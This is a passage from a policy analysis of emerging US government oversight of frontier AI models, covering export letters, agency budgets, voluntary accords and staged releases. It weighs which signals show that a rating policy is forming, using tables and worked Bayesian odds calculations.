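| Known consequences | Partly: up to 30 days of government access if the developer agrees | Passes: a licence requirement backed by criminal penalties | Can't tell | Fails: no penalty |
| Equal use | Can't tell: no public list of covered models | Fails: it applied to one company | Can't tell | Partly: the same terms for six companies |
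| Way to contest | Fails: no appeal | Fails: private talks, and very narrow review in court | Can't tell | Doesn't apply: officials decide nothing |
| Money and staff | Partly: existing funds only | Partly: BIS can enforce, but it relied on CAISI to assess the models | Partly: existing funds only | Partly: companies would pay for their own auditors |

The most debatable verdict is that the letter fails on equal use. Officials may have had good reasons to treat Anthropic's models differently from GPT-5.5, but if nobody can check those reasons, the next company can't use them to predict how its own models will be treated.

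The government has most of the parts of a policy, but there is no public evidence that it has connected them. The NSA rates models under the order and Commerce punishes companies by letter, but these steps would make a policy only if a high rating led to a letter. Commerce acted seven weeks before the NSA's test was due, and Kessler pointed to CAISI's work, not the NSA's. The Center for American Progress argues that "No single step creates a licensing regime, but together they amount to one," which is a reasonable description of the pressure on companies but doesn't show that a rating leads to a letter. Officials could improve several verdicts at once by publishing which test result leads to which restriction.

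### Money and staff in December 2026

Budget documents are useful evidence because they are public, dated and hard to produce for show. So far, they show little sign that the government is building a permanent system for rating models.

In fiscal year 2026, which ended on September 30, NIST had at least $55 million for AI research and measurement. Up to $10 million of that was for expanding its AI work through CAISI, according to Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations Tech Funding in Commerce Justice and Science Bill*, though CAISI may have received less. Assuming an experienced tester costs $300,000 a year in pay and overheads, $10 million would employ 33 testers and leave almost nothing for building simulated networks.

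BIS, which would enforce an export restriction, is much larger. It got $235 million for the same year, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *FY26 CJS Bill Summary and Highlights*. The committee's proposal for fiscal 2027 would raise this by 76%, to $414.2 million, according to its summary *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*. The summary gives the purpose only as protecting advanced technologies from foreign adversaries, and BIS also has to stop chip smuggling and enforce its new rule on foreign data centres. Senators might well propose the same increase even if nobody planned to rate models, so it is a much weaker signal than money specifically for rating models would be.

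The proposal is also a long way from law. The bill text, *Making appropriations for the Departments of Commerce and Justice* (2026), is dated November 12 and marked as a draft for the committee's own use. The administration wants to cut the Commerce Department's overall budget by 12.4%, to $9.7 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of FY2027 Appropriations for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (CJS)*. That cut is weak evidence against a policy, because one bureau can grow while the department shrinks. The House Appropriations Committee Democrats' *FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Summary* reports that the House bill has $725 million, not counting local projects, for all of NIST's research and measurement programmes, which range from atomic clocks to fire research.

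None of these amounts is settled. The government is running on a stopgap law that expires on December 11, according to the Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*. Stopgap laws usually continue the previous year's amounts and stop agencies from starting new programmes, so another one would probably leave CAISI's budget and programmes about the same.

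Headlines about "funding" a new centre can also mislead, because Congress authorizes spending on a programme in one step and provides the money in another, called an appropriation. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that a House committee approved a bill in June to put CAISI into law and authorize its funding. That vote gave CAISI no money. The $100 million a year in the June draft of the Great American AI Act would be ten times CAISI's ceiling for 2026, but it would also need an appropriation.

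There is less evidence on staffing. According to the Congressional Research Service, the June order gave the government's personnel office until August 1 to widen the hiring routes for cybersecurity specialists through the U.S. Tech Force, a federal recruitment programme. A new hiring route doesn't by itself fill posts, and the specialists it brings in may defend agency email systems rather than evaluate AI models. Job advertisements for people to evaluate AI models would be better evidence.

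The NSA's budget is classified, so none of these documents would show whether the agency has five people testing models or fifty. The lack of a public budget line for cyber testing is therefore informative for CAISI but not for the NSA.

### What to look for

A signal is strong if officials would be unlikely to produce it without a policy. A regulation is a stronger signal than a speech because it takes months of legal work and restricts the officials who wrote it as well as the companies.

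| Signal | Where it appears | Strength | What could mimic it | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published guidance or criteria | Websites of the White House, NSA, NIST or BIS | Strong if it gives a standard and its consequences | A fact sheet of general principles | None; officials withheld the whole framework on October 30 |
| Federal Register rule | The Federal Register, the government's daily journal of rules and notices | Very strong once final | A request for comments, or a rule on chips that mentions AI | November's rule covers foreign data centres; no reported rule rates models |
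| Export control entry | The Commerce Control List | Very strong if cyber capability defines it | An entry based on computing, or one that BIS doesn't enforce | None for weights since November 19 |
| Second designation on the same standard | Agency letters and company statements | Strong if both decisions cite that standard | A company's own decision to hold back a model | None public |
| Budget line | Appropriations acts and the reports that go with them | Moderate; stronger if it pays for testing staff | A general increase, or an authorization without cash | Up to $10 million for CAISI in fiscal 2026; 2027 unsettled |
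| Ruling on the merits | Court dockets | Strong on what officials may do, weak on how they rate models | A dismissal for mootness, or a temporary order | None reported on the export letter or the framework |
| Enacted bill | Congress.gov, with a public law number | Very strong | A committee vote, or passage by one chamber | None |

The second designation is the easiest of these to misread, because a company's own pause can look just like a government restriction from outside. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports, for example, that on September 28 OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns. A decision counts as a second designation only if an official makes it and bases it on the same standard as the first.

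A ruling on the merits, which decides who is right about the law, could confirm Commerce's power over remote access without giving outsiders a threshold. The two Pentagon rulings don't belong in this row because they concern procurement.

The stopgap law expires on December 11, frontier developers have until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors, and BIS is taking comments on its November rule until January 19. Developers could use their comments to ask for a new export-control entry based on cyber capability. If BIS proposed one, that would be the clearest sign yet that officials want a standing rule.

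### Signals that mislead

Officials' saying they met a deadline is weak evidence that a policy is forming if they don't release the text. The White House's claim that it finished the August framework on time is probably true, since the withheld document is dated July 31. But the document may not settle the hard questions, and an administration has good reason to announce a finished framework even if the text is nearly empty.

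Accords without enforcement are easy to overrate because the ceremony is public and the signatories are famous. The September commitment is one page long, according to Basu, and Rugaber and colleagues note that companies had already taken or promised some of its measures. Its only statement on regulation is that "it may make sense to codify these steps" over time. Trump said the same day that the government wouldn't limit AI's development or support calls for "guardrails". Together, these statements are, if anything, slight evidence that a binding rule is not forming.

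Shri Narayanan of the University of Southern California told the Associated Press that the voluntary accord balances regulation with room to innovate, including on safety. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center replied in effect that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the danger. Trump promised to name someone to oversee the accord. If that person published audit results, or publicly removed a company that had skipped its audit, the accord would start to work like a rule.

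A letter to one company misleads in the opposite way, because it has real force. Lutnick's letter showed that officials had a tool and were willing to use it, but not when they would use it again. BIS letters about chips have often preceded a public rule, so in June it was reasonable to treat the letter as modest evidence that a rule was coming. But nearly six months have passed without one, and an AI regulation that BIS wrote in November removed the only export category for model weights. So the letter is weaker evidence of a forming policy now than it was in the summer.

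Settlements can also create a false impression of progress. A company in Anthropic's position next year couldn't cite the June deal as law, and officials might not offer it the same terms. If Legion's lawsuit ends without a ruling on the merits, journalists may report that the dispute is over even though the legal question is still open. A settlement would be better evidence that a policy is forming if the government published its terms and offered them to every developer.

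### A policy that leaves few traces

The lack of a published policy doesn't prove that there is no policy. Officials could be applying the same secret threshold to every model, with the same consequence each time, and that would be a policy, even if a bad one. The Tech Policy Press article judges the framework by whether a developer, a business customer or a member of Congress could answer five questions, starting with what makes a model covered. This is a good test of openness, but a secret policy would fail it even if officials applied the policy consistently.

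Some of the evidence fits a secret policy fairly well. On June 26, Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 both went to limited groups of partners that the government knew about. The Center for American Progress quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, calling the GPT-5.6 arrangement "Bad news". He said the company had planned an open launch until the government asked for a limited one, and that it was working with the government toward a general release. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had given the "green light", and the wider launch came the next day.

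The withheld messages about trusted partners begin the day before those two releases and cover twelve weeks, so officials were evidently doing something regularly. But they may have been either applying a rule or deciding each case separately.

Later releases could help an outsider tell these apart. If officials are using a threshold, the models they ask companies to release in stages should have higher cyber scores than the models they leave alone. Suppose six models come out and officials ask for a staged release of three. If they picked at random, they would have a 1 in 20 chance of picking the three highest-scoring models, because there are 20 ways to choose three models from six. Picking those three would therefore be decent evidence of a threshold, but not proof, because companies sometimes hold back their strongest models on their own, as Anthropic did in April before the order existed.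 An observer would need to know who asked for the delay, which OpenAI disclosed but another company might not.

Signs of a policy may also appear in documents written for other purposes. A company that sells shares to the public must tell investors about material risks, so a prospectus could mention a government review that regularly delays products. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares this autumn. Contracts with large customers might also include a clause about such delays. The proposed AI Incident Reporting Act would require the Commerce Department to notify congressional leaders and the relevant committees when it receives a report of a serious incident, according to Tech Policy Press. Some of the evidence would then reach people outside the administration, though not necessarily the public.

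### How far a signal should change a reader's mind

Probability gives a simple way to keep weak signals from counting too much. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that a policy is forming, meaning that within a year officials will be rating models under a standard that passes at least four of the six tests. The 20% is only an illustration. It is easier to work with as odds, which are the chance that the claim is true divided by the chance that it is false, so here 0.20 / 0.80 = 0.25. The rule for updating is

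new odds = old odds × (chance of the signal if a policy is forming / chance of the signal if it isn't).

Suppose a second company receives a restriction that cites the same written standard as the first company's did. The reader thinks this has a 30% chance of happening if a policy is forming and a 10% chance if it isn't, so the odds that a policy is forming triple from 0.25 to 0.75. That is a probability of 0.75 / 1.75, or about 43%.

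If officials announce that they have met a deadline without releasing any text, the announcement is weak evidence that a policy is forming. Officials like to announce finished work, so the reader might expect such an announcement 88% of the time if a policy is forming and 80% of the time if it isn't. The ratio is 1.1, which raises the odds from 0.25 to 0.275 and the probability from 20% to about 22%.

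| Signal | If a policy is forming | If it isn't | Ratio | 20% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second restriction citing the same standard | 30% | 10% | 3 | 43% |
| Deadline reported as met, no text | 88% | 80% | 1.1 | 22% |

The percentages in the middle columns are guesses, and careful readers could dispute them. Writing them down helps because people can then disagree about something specific, such as how often officials would announce a finished framework that contained very little.

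The same method shows how much to infer if officials publish nothing. Suppose two readers each put the chance that a policy is forming at 20%, and no standard has been published by the end of the year. The first reader expected a standard by then 60% of the time if a policy was forming and 20% of the time otherwise. This reader should multiply the odds by 0.40 / 0.80, which lowers the estimate to about 11%. The second expected secrecy either way and put the two chances at 15% and 5%. Multiplying the odds by 0.85 / 0.95 lowers this reader's estimate only to about 18%. A published standard would have tripled the odds for both readers, but its absence is weaker evidence for the second, whose expectation of secrecy better fits this administration's record.

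Multiplying ratios works only when the signals are independent of each other, both if a policy is forming and if it isn't. Five news stories about the same August announcement all rest on one official's statement, so the reader should count them as one signal. At a ratio of 1.1, that signal raises an estimate of 20% to about 22%, whereas counting each story separately would raise it to about 29%.
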